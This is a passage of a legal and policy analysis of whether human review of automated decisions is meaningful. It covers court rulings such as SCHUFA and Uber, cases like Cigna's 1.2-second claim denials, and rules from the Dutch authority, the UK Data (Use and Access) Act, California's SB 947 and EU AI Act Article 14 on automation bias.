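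The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation it didn't have, while the agency that had one would not have to provide it. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

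This test reaches further than one based on the reviewer's authority. The lender's staff were free to ignore the score, but the court based its decision on how far the outcome depended on it. By the same reasoning, the software's recommendation at the benefits office would be the decision if the caseworker almost always followed it. The case concerned two separate companies, so the court did not have to rule on a reviewer and a machine in the same organisation, but its concern about circumvention seems just as strong there.

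But a reviewer can depend heavily on a machine without over-relying on it. When errors are rare, even the ideal observer described earlier almost always follows the machine. A court that looked only at how often outcomes match recommendations could not tell her from a nominal reviewer, and would be more likely to rule against both as the system improved. The court set no threshold for "strongly", which leaves room to consider how the reviewer reaches her decisions.

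On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review was more than nominal, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. The company said that specialist staff in Kraków investigated such cases and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show what qualifications the staff had or that they had done much beyond confirming the software's findings. Nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The court concluded that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The Ola judgment dealt with other uses of automation, including a score for the likelihood that a driver would commit fraud.

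The Uber judgment makes nominal review harder to defend in two ways. The company had to prove that the review was real, so the drivers could win without access to its internal records. A second signature was not enough to prove this, which fits the flight-simulator finding that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone.

Uber lost largely because it could not substantiate its claims, so another company could still satisfy the judgment with paperwork. It could file each reviewer's training record with a reasoned note on every case, and its staff could write each note to fit the software's conclusion. They might do so in good faith, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that had never appeared. Hearing from the driver would be harder to fake, and it would give the reviewer evidence that the software lacked.

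### Polish job centres and Cigna's doctors

Figures on how often reviewers disagree with the system, or how long they take, can show more directly that review is nominal. In Poland's system for sorting job seekers, advisers changed fewer than one profile in a hundred, according to official figures published by the digital-rights group Panoptykon Foundation.

A very accurate tool would also produce a low rate of overrides. But that rate limits the share of errors reviewers can catch, because they cannot correct more profiles than they change. If the Polish tool put one person in ten in the wrong category, advisers who changed 1 per cent of profiles caught at most a tenth of the errors. One would need the tool's error rate to know whether that happened.

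The evidence counts against accuracy as the explanation for the Polish system's low override rate. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the staff handbook warned that the system recorded every change, including corrections to data. It also reports that fear of punishment made staff reluctant to depart from the result. One adviser recalled a trainer telling staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff did have the power to override the result, so an inspector who checked only for that power would have passed the system.

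In March 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica on PxDx, a claims procedure at the American health insurer Cigna. Software checked the treatment on each claim against those Cigna accepted for the diagnosis, and a company doctor signed off on the denials when they didn't match. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At the caseworker's 96 seconds per claim, the same claims would have taken 8,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said the system let doctors submit denials in batches without opening a file.

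Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the procedure sped up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and that the review came after patients had received their care. Those points are relevant to how much harm a wrong denial does, but 1.2 seconds is still too short to read a medical file. Patients sued in a federal court in California in July 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

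Article 22 does not apply to Cigna's American patients, but the case shows why review time is useful evidence. A low override rate may only mean that the system is rarely wrong, but an average of 1.2 seconds rules out individual review whatever the system's error rate. A long review time does not prove that the review was real, because a reviewer can keep a file open for ten minutes and still just accept the machine's answer. Other methods, such as planting errors, are needed to show that the reviewer would have caught a mistake.

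### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch authority published its final guidance on meaningful intervention on 23 July 2025, organised under the headings of people, technology, process and governance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance as practical help for organisations and adds that intervention must not be merely symbolic. The March consultation draft lists questions organisations should ask themselves, some of which address over-reliance.

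| Heading | Questions in the draft | Would the answers expose a reviewer who accepts everything? |
|---|---|---|
| People | Does the reviewer have information the algorithm lacks? Could she decide without it? | No, because she may have the information and the skill and use neither |
| Technology and design | What does she see first? Does every case on her screen come from the algorithm? | Not directly, but the answers show how strongly the design encourages acceptance |
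| Process | How long does she have for each case? Does she suffer if she overrules the algorithm? | Yes, if the time is absurdly short |
| Governance | How often do reviewers override? Do they notice misleading data put in on purpose? | Overrides alone are ambiguous, but planted errors would expose her |

Several of the draft's examples concern people who have authority but can't use it, and in two of them the obstacle wouldn't appear in a job description. In one, a manager receives an alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change the record. In the other, an intermediary handling insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favor too often.

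Other examples show what a human reviewer can add. In one, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and the reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an ordinary amount look fraudulent, and the reviewer recognises the typing error. The draft warns that a decision could still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide which information matters.

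The draft also suggests ways to make acceptance less automatic. An organisation can ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. It can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm has selected for investigation, so that reviewers cannot assume that everyone on the list belongs there. But adding random people lowers the share of real cases on the list, and the prevalence effect suggests that reviewers may then miss more of them.

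The authority sets no minimum time for a review. It says that less time makes intervention less meaningful, but that the ideal amount depends on the context. This is sensible, since checking a date of birth takes less time than checking a medical history, but it also means that a firm accused of giving its reviewers too little time can always argue about the context. The authority describes its draft as a tool and not a checklist, so an organisation does not break a rule by leaving out planted errors.

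Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) says the final guidance also calls for monitoring measures such as override rates. The guidance addresses over-reliance more fully than any other regulator's test of meaningful involvement. However, checking whether reviewers catch known errors, which would provide the strongest evidence it mentions, is optional.

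### The letter to the Dutch tax administration

The authority could soon apply its test to a large organisation, the Dutch tax administration. The administration uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and taxpayers for extra attention, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. In an October 2024 opinion, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had said that the government could use such tools without specific legislation if, among other conditions, meaningful human intervention came before any significant consequence for the taxpayer. The tax administration therefore had a strong reason to report human involvement, which would help it avoid the need for specific legislation.

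The administration told the authority that a person intervened in more than three quarters of the tools and that nobody did in almost 15 per cent. It did not know about the small remainder. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the administration still had to find out whether the intervention was meaningful, so the authority did not treat the first figure as proof of compliance. Cases without human intervention were not automatically unlawful, since Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, and an ordinary extra check usually has none.

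The annex adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if time pressure or an unclear system hampers the employee involved. Working conditions therefore matter legally in a way they would not if the test were only whether an employee was present. Doubling an employee's caseload, for example, could make the use of the tool unlawful.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), a letter dated 8 August, urgently requested a plan by 1 December for testing every tool. The authority's main worry was discrimination, because more than half the tools used selection criteria that rested on general experience or had no documented basis. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025) records that officials told their minister the authority could not establish from the available information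 whether the administration complied with Article 22. According to the officials, one of the authority's three concerns was that meaningful intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.

The plan arrived on time, but the two sides disagreed about how to define human intervention. The administration's definition depended on whether the employee could judge well enough that a selection was justified in a particular case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens replied in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten* that the way an organisation arranges the intervention is essential. The employee must be competent to take the final decision, understand broadly how the tool reaches its results, have all the relevant data, and be able to change the outcome.

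The administration's definition comes closer to measuring performance, because the ability to tell justified selections from unjustified ones is what signal detection theory calls sensitivity. But it doesn't cover whether the employee has the time or freedom to act on her judgement. The authority's definition covers those conditions, but an employee could enjoy all of them and still accept every selection. A complete test would need both definitions, along with evidence of which unjustified selections the employee catches.

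In February 2026 the authority judged the plan a solid basis for improvement. The administration will do the testing itself, and aims to finish with the tools that carry the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and to repair any defects afterwards. The authority will monitor progress and carry out follow-up checks. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) warns that delay may lead to heavier enforcement. So far this is closer to an audit than a penalty, but a public body that had answered "yes, a person is involved" now has to examine what that person does, which a ban on solely automated decisions does not achieve by itself.

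### Britain's move from prohibition to safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament put the same words into the Data Protection Act's rules for law enforcement (*Automated individual decision-making*, 2018).

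The word "meaningful", which in EU law comes from guidelines, is now in the British statute. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far profiling produced the decision, which suggests that the reviewer's reliance on the automated output matters. But the Act does not define meaningful involvement, and it lets a minister decide by regulation whether certain kinds of involvement count. A minister could use that power to exclude one-second approvals, or to accept cursory review across a whole sector.

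The Act also changed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. An organisation can now openly automate many significant decisions if it tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for decisions involving sensitive data.

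This weakens the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer. Under the old rule, an organisation might need one to use a system at all, whereas now a reviewer only spares it from providing the four safeguards. But people lose the general prohibition and have to challenge bad decisions themselves, which Green complained about in similar laws. The old incentive also remains for sensitive data. The caseworker's files contain medical certificates, so her agency may still need a reviewer before it can lawfully use its software.

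The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* interprets "decision" broadly, but says that a decision must involve some evaluation or analysis of personal information, not just the application of a rule that a human has already set. A payment that stops automatically on a claimant's eighteenth birthday would therefore probably fall outside the rules, with or without a reviewer.

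The ICO's evidence from recruitment shows that a person can be involved in a hiring process without reviewing every candidate. In its *Meaningful human involvement*, employers said that hiring managers looked at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and picked candidates for the next stage by hand, which the employers argued was meaningful involvement. But managers with many applications often seemed not to look at the scores or answers of lower-ranked candidates. For those candidates, they were rubber-stamping the score or not intervening at all.

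The managers here reviewed the applications of the people they invited, but only nominally reviewed those of the people they rejected, who were the ones with reason to complain. An average review time would hide this, because a manager who spends 20 minutes on each of the top 15 applications and none on the other 285 still averages one minute per application. She also wouldn't learn from her mistakes, since she never meets the good candidates whom the software ranked too low. To find those errors, an employer would need someone to read a sample of the low-scoring applications.

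ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Regulations that came into force on 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the new guidance will inform that code. The recruitment findings show that the regulator is willing to question whether human involvement is meaningful even when a manager is present. A code could make that approach more predictable by stating what records an employer must keep about the applicants it rejects.

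### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU rule in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a rule that organisations may make them only in the three situations that are already exceptions. It would also settle a dispute about the contract exception by stating that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

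The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopt it. Its wording would matter most for private companies. At present, a lender that could employ loan officers has reason to doubt that full automation counts as necessary, so it may prefer to keep an officer in the process. Under the new text, it could automate openly but would have to give applicants the right to human intervention afterwards. This would remove some nominal reviewers, as the British reform does, but also some real ones. Public bodies would still need a law to authorise automation, and the text does not define what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful.

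### California's corroboration rule

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law also requires an employer who relies "primarily" on a system's output to direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if that person cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

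Under the Californian law, whose full text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the person may corroborate the decision with the data collected or used to produce the output "or" with other relevant information, such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. The "or" allows a reviewer to rely on the original data alone. In the Dutch warehouse example, a reviewer who checks the clock-in data will confirm that the employee was late, but would learn about the dentist only from another source, which the law permits her to consult but does not require.

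A reviewer can sometimes catch a mistake using only the data that the system collected or used. A legislative analysis mentions a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut in front of them. The log of violations would support the penalty, but the video would show the other car cutting in. A reviewer who checks the raw data can therefore catch errors of interpretation, but not errors in the data itself, such as a record that belongs to a different employee.

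In June 2026, an earlier version of the bill required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). That version also gave workers a copy of up to 12 months of the data behind a decision, whereas the final law gives them only a description. An independent investigation would have pushed employers towards separate evidence and a fresh judgement. "Corroborate" instead directs the reviewer to look for support for a conclusion she already has, and the experiments on automated advice suggest that people are good at finding such support.

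The word "primarily" creates a new threshold, and employers still have an incentive to stay below it. An employer that relies on a system heavily, but not primarily, has no duty to corroborate anything or to notify the employee. The law doesn't define "primarily". But once someone shows that a system played a part, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This resembles the Amsterdam court's approach and is probably the law's strongest protection against employers inventing human review.

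Every lawful notice must tell the employee that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, so the statement is poor evidence that anyone did the review well. An employee who doubts the review has limited means of checking it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill let workers sue for damages, but legislators removed that right. National Law Review (2026) notes that employees can bring actions for civil penalties on the state's behalf but cannot recover lost wages or compensation for distress under the law. The law does not cover gig workers.

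The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper investigation takes a manager one hour and costs $60, an employer that skips it saves money unless the chance of a penalty is above 12 per cent. Punitive damages and legal fees could change that calculation, but an employee first has to discover that the corroboration was only nominal. The law limits over-reliance by requiring a reviewer to have something to corroborate the output with, but it does not cover a reviewer who glances at the same data and agrees.

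### Platform workers in the EU

Gig workers have more protection on paper in the EU. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or make another decision that does equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform can't avoid it by asking drivers to agree to automated decisions.

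On its own, that rule only requires a person to take part, and someone who clicks "confirm" could claim to have taken the decision. The directive also requires the platform to ensure that the people who oversee its automated systems have the competence, training and authority they need, including authority to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. Such a protection would have helped the Polish advisers, who had real power to override decisions but reasonably feared using it.

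Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives, how individual decisions by their automated systems affect people. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may include changing or abandoning the system. Because the evaluation covers outcomes across many cases, it can reveal a pattern of wrongful suspensions even if a reviewer signed each one. The platform does not have to measure separately how many of the system's errors its reviewers catch.

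A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons and can ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation. The second reviewer may have evidence the first lacked, because a driver can explain that a suspicious detour followed a road closure or that someone else used his account.

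## The duty of effective oversight in the EU AI Act

An organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a human reviewer. The AI Act largely closes that loophole for the systems it covers. It classifies some AI systems as *high-risk* based on their purpose and requires that people be able to oversee them effectively. An agency that adds a supervisor meets one of the Act's conditions but must still meet the others.

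Most of these conditions bind the *provider*, which develops and markets a system. The *deployer*, which uses it, has fewer duties. In the benefits office, the software company is the provider and the caseworker's agency is the deployer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

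### Whether a human reviewer takes a system out of the high-risk class

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Many medical devices fall into this group. A system can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including policing, hiring and essential public benefits. The caseworker's software would fall under Annex III because it helps decide who gets a payment.

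Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the software is still high-risk if it only advises the caseworker and she makes the decision. Classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, which a human reviewer does not change, so a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice has the last word. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

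Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets one of four conditions, which the Commission wants providers to read narrowly.

| Condition | A system that could be exempt | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as more or less useful |
| Improving finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
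| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Compares completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Gives an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in a particular case |

The caseworker's software recommends an outcome in every case, so it meets none of these conditions. It would probably fail anyway, because a system that profiles people can never use the exception, and evaluating someone's health or finances is profiling. The provider could not get around this by splitting the software into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influenced the decision.

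The condition on detecting patterns is a weak point because, under it, human review does help to take a system out of the high-risk class. The system must not replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Suppose the agency buys a second tool that compares the caseworker's finished decisions with older ones and flags any that are unusual. If she reverses every decision it flags, the tool is determining outcomes, even though its provider may have exempted it on the assumption that she would use her own judgment.

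Laux and Ruschemeier raised this problem before the draft guidelines appeared. They pointed out that people can over-rely on a system meant only to support them, that the provider assesses its own system with no prior check by an authority, and that the Act sets no standard for the reviewer's role. Once a system is exempt, Article 14, including its clause on automation bias, no longer applies. They suggested that providers should be required to address that clause before claiming the exemption.

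The Commission's draft answers part of the objection by defining proper review as meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer is expected to reconsider the original evidence along with the tool's output, but the draft does not instruct providers to check whether reviewers do so. Authorities can later reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Providers must still document their assessment and register exempt systems in an EU database, but a July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), removed the short summary of their reasons from the database entry. This may make deliberate misclassification harder for authorities to spot.

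### What Article 14 asks providers to build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters especially where such risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

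Under that wording, supervisors are responsible for catching the errors that engineering and testing have failed to remove. If the Act's other requirements work well, these errors will be rare, which is when people miss the largest share of them. The Act therefore tends to create the conditions in which supervision is weakest. However, it avoids Green's main complaint about older policies, which was that they expected supervision to make unreliable systems safe.

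A provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. According to the Act's preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute, they should include built-in limits that the system cannot override, where appropriate. For example, a benefits system might be unable to stop a disabled claimant's payments without a new medical report, a limit that works even if the caseworker is tired.

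The article then lists five things the system must enable supervisors to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS rejects twelve common assumptions about people and automated systems. Several of its examples show how a supervisor can lack one of these abilities or gain little from having it.

| What the supervisor must be able to do | Assumption the EDPS rejects | Its example |
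|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Systems hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British GP service, missed signs of heart attacks |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A decision is not automated if a person supervises the system | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's reoffending scores although the decision was theirs |
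| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations led to worse choices of antidepressant |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Supervisors have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change how England's exam regulator used a grading algorithm in 2020 |
| Intervene or stop the system | People and machines complement each other | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control that pushed the nose down |

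The EDPS chose these cases because supervision failed in them, so they do not show how often it fails. Some support Article 14. Boeing's pilots had too little training and information about the automatic control, and a provider that left supervisors so badly informed would break the rule on understanding a system's limits. The grading algorithm gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. It is a harder case for the Act because only the regulator that used the algorithm, and no change to the software, could have given the advisory group any power.

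Article 14 also calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Which state is safe depends on what the system does. Suspending all payments would harm the people the benefits system serves, so its safe state might be to continue existing payments until someone decides otherwise. A stop button helps only if someone has noticed the error.

The EDPS says its paper is not a legal interpretation, and its practical advice is stricter than a literal reading of Article 14. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it wants the deployer to treat the system as if it were deciding on its own and to design supervision accordingly. It also recommends regular outside audits of how far supervisors depend on the system. One such audit examined VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses domestic violence risk, and found that police officers followed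 its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with the Polish job centres, that figure is hard to interpret without the tool's error rate.

### Two people for each biometric match

Besides equipping the supervisor, Article 14 bars deployers of *remote biometric identification* systems from acting on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such systems establish who someone is by comparing their face, walk or other bodily traits with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of an automated border gate. The rule applies if the gate searches a criminal database for a traveller's face, but not if it only compares her face with the photograph in her own passport, because it is then verifying her identity.

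The value of a second person depends on how independent they are of the first. The EDPS distinguishes sequential checks, in which one person reviews another's decision, from parallel checks, in which both decide without knowing the other's answer. It expects parallel checks to reduce the influence of the first judgement, but gives no measurements. In the flight-simulator experiments, a second crew member did not reduce automation errors, but the two shared a cockpit and could influence each other, so the result is weak evidence about people who check separately. The Swedish breast-screening trial is also only indirect evidence, because software replaced the second reader for many mammograms.

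To see how much the checkers' independence could matter, suppose a system produces 10,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong. Each checker catches 60 per cent of the wrong matches and rejects 1 per cent of the correct ones, and the deployer acts on a match only if every checker confirms it.

| Who checks | Wrong matches caught, out of 100 | Correct matches rejected, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 60 | 99 |
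| Two people who decide independently | 84 | 197 |
| Two people, the second of whom always agrees with the first | 60 | 99 |

Two independent checkers let through 16 wrong matches instead of 40, but they also reject twice as many correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong match leads to an arrest and rejecting a correct one only means losing a lead. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because two people looking at the same blurred image of a lookalike are likely to make the same mistake.

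The word "separately" suggests that lawmakers wanted independent checks, but Article 14 does not forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. According to the preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications. Those records would not show whether the second person studied the faces or just confirmed the first one's answer.

The rule also has a large exception for police, migration, border and asylum uses where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can get someone detained or stopped at a border, so the Act's most concrete supervision rule may not apply where people need it most.

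### Awareness of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. The European Parliament had earlier cited experiments on over-reliance and called for safety by design as well as training, but the final preamble omits that explanation.

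Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. A provider worried about breaking the law might add so many warnings to its software that caseworkers overturn correct recommendations, harming both claimants and the agency. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred some human error to a loss of human control. That preference is defensible if the errors a supervisor catches are much more serious than the ones she adds. But the Act does not state this preference, and a provider cannot tell from its text how many needless overrides are too many.

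#### The provider's duty and the deployer's workplace

The clause on automation bias binds the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias. The software company that provides the system designs the caseworker's screen and writes the instructions. The agency that deploys it decides how many cases she reviews, what training she gets, and whether her manager discourages overrides. An agency that assigns her 300 cases in an eight-hour day leaves her 96 seconds for each, even if the company has done everything it can.

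Article 26(2) partly fills this gap. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read it together with Article 14, so that where deployers control the causes of the bias, they must also make supervisors aware of it. They call this reading plausible, and no court has yet confirmed it. "Support" could include enough time for each case, but the Act sets no minimum.

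Providers can also influence how deployers organise oversight through the instructions for use. Deployers must follow these instructions and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, according to a summary of the rules by VDE, a German engineering association. The software company could therefore state that one person should review no more than, say, 50 cases a day, and the agency would have to comply. But the company would then be telling buyers that its product needs six caseworkers where the agency had planned for one, and a rival with vaguer instructions would look much cheaper.

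#### Proving that someone was unaware

Awareness is hard to inspect because it is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the reading that a provider can fulfil its duty just by putting a sentence about automation bias in the manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they argue, and a provider that never checks whether its warning works cannot know that the oversight is effective. Even real awareness may not be enough. The clinicians in the knee experiment had been told not to rely completely on the AI, and bad advice still misled some of them.

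One bad decision is weak evidence of the bias. If the caseworker approves a wrongful refusal, she may have deferred to the software, or the file may have been so confusing that she would have made the same mistake alone. Psychologists need many decisions to identify the bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier think that re-creating a workplace as an experiment for a court case would usually cost too much. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information supervisors received and the time stamps on their decisions. Time stamps would have exposed Cigna's doctors, but they would not reveal that a reviewer who spends five minutes on each file is only looking for reasons to agree with the software.

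In some jobs, people also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result is unfair by the provider's own measure. The supervisor might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies less on statistics than on context. With numbers this small, picking one more woman would have raised the ratio to 100 per cent. If the supervisor approves the list, nobody can easily tell whether she over-relied on the system or used her judgement.

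This difficulty is greater for some uses than for others. Whether a claimant's file contained a medical certificate is a question of fact, and an agency can count how often its caseworkers miss one. The Act could require evidence about such errors without first defining fairness.

#### A reference to the state of research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with that research and act on it. The clause would cover every relevant bias. The best version would require testing each supervision arrangement, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose that cost for every high-risk system. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

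Such a clause would make it hard for a provider to defend relying on a warning in the manual, since the experiments give little support to general warnings. The clause would be less decisive where the experiments conflict, as they do on how much it helps supervisors to form their own view first, because a firm could pick the study that suited its product. A checklist would also mostly describe working conditions, so an inspector could tick every item without learning how many errors the supervisors catch.

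The authors chose standards because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. The EU did amend it a year later, but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

### Later deadlines and exempt products

Article 14 was due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force six days earlier, postponed that date. Lawmakers' reasons included the late preparation of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates also apply to the deployer's duties in Article 26, according to the Future of Life Institute's text.

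| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, such as hiring and public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use before those dates | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Other systems already in use before those dates | Only if the design changes significantly |

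If the caseworker's agency installs its software in November 2027, it may have until August 2030 to comply. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in the same month may never have to comply, as long as nobody significantly changes the system's design. Both have a reason to buy early and keep later changes modest. This could discourage changes that would help supervisors, because redesigning a screen to make errors easier to see might bring the whole system under the Act.

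The amendment also changes which products Article 14 covers. The article does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own EU safety rules, and the amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must instead add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect those of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, it must specify by August 2027 where product law already protects people equally well. Parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 14, may then not apply in full.

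Until the new dates arrive, supervisors benefit mainly from the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which the amendment also weakened. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26(2) still contains a stricter requirement that supervisors of high-risk systems have the necessary competence and training, but it does not yet apply.

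### The draft standard on human oversight

The delay was meant to give standards bodies time to finish their work. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the Commission has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could therefore determine in practice what "effectively" means in Article 14.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, originally planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one standard. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still referred to that plan in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which contains recommendations for firms to use until the standards are ready. Oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*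 (2026). BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as mainly for organisations, in any sector, that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the draft, and only the table of contents is free. The headings show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires. Four of the headings concern problems central to the catch-22, and each raises questions that a useful standard would have to answer.

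| Heading in the draft | What a useful rule would have to settle |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long a supervisor needs to notice a problem, understand it and act |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What the provider must do when no person could act in time |
| Overload and conflict | How much work is too much, and which task comes first when a supervisor has several |
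| Testing for automation bias | Who takes the test, what errors it contains and what score is good enough |

Another clause, on the same page as the one on testing, covers awareness of automation bias. The contents also list three kinds of safeguard: review after the event, intervention when an alert sounds, and continuous monitoring. Headings on biometric identification cover preventing the release of unreviewed matches and the independence of the people who review them. If the independence clause keeps the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer, it could supply a safeguard that Article 14 omits.

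The standards organisations have also shortened their own procedure. In October 2025 their technical board decided that key AI standards could skip the usual formal vote and go straight to publication after a favourable vote at the enquiry stage, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Small groups of experts already working on the standards would finish the texts. This makes providers more likely to have a standard before December 2027, but it leaves less opportunity to object if the final version has a weak test for automation bias.

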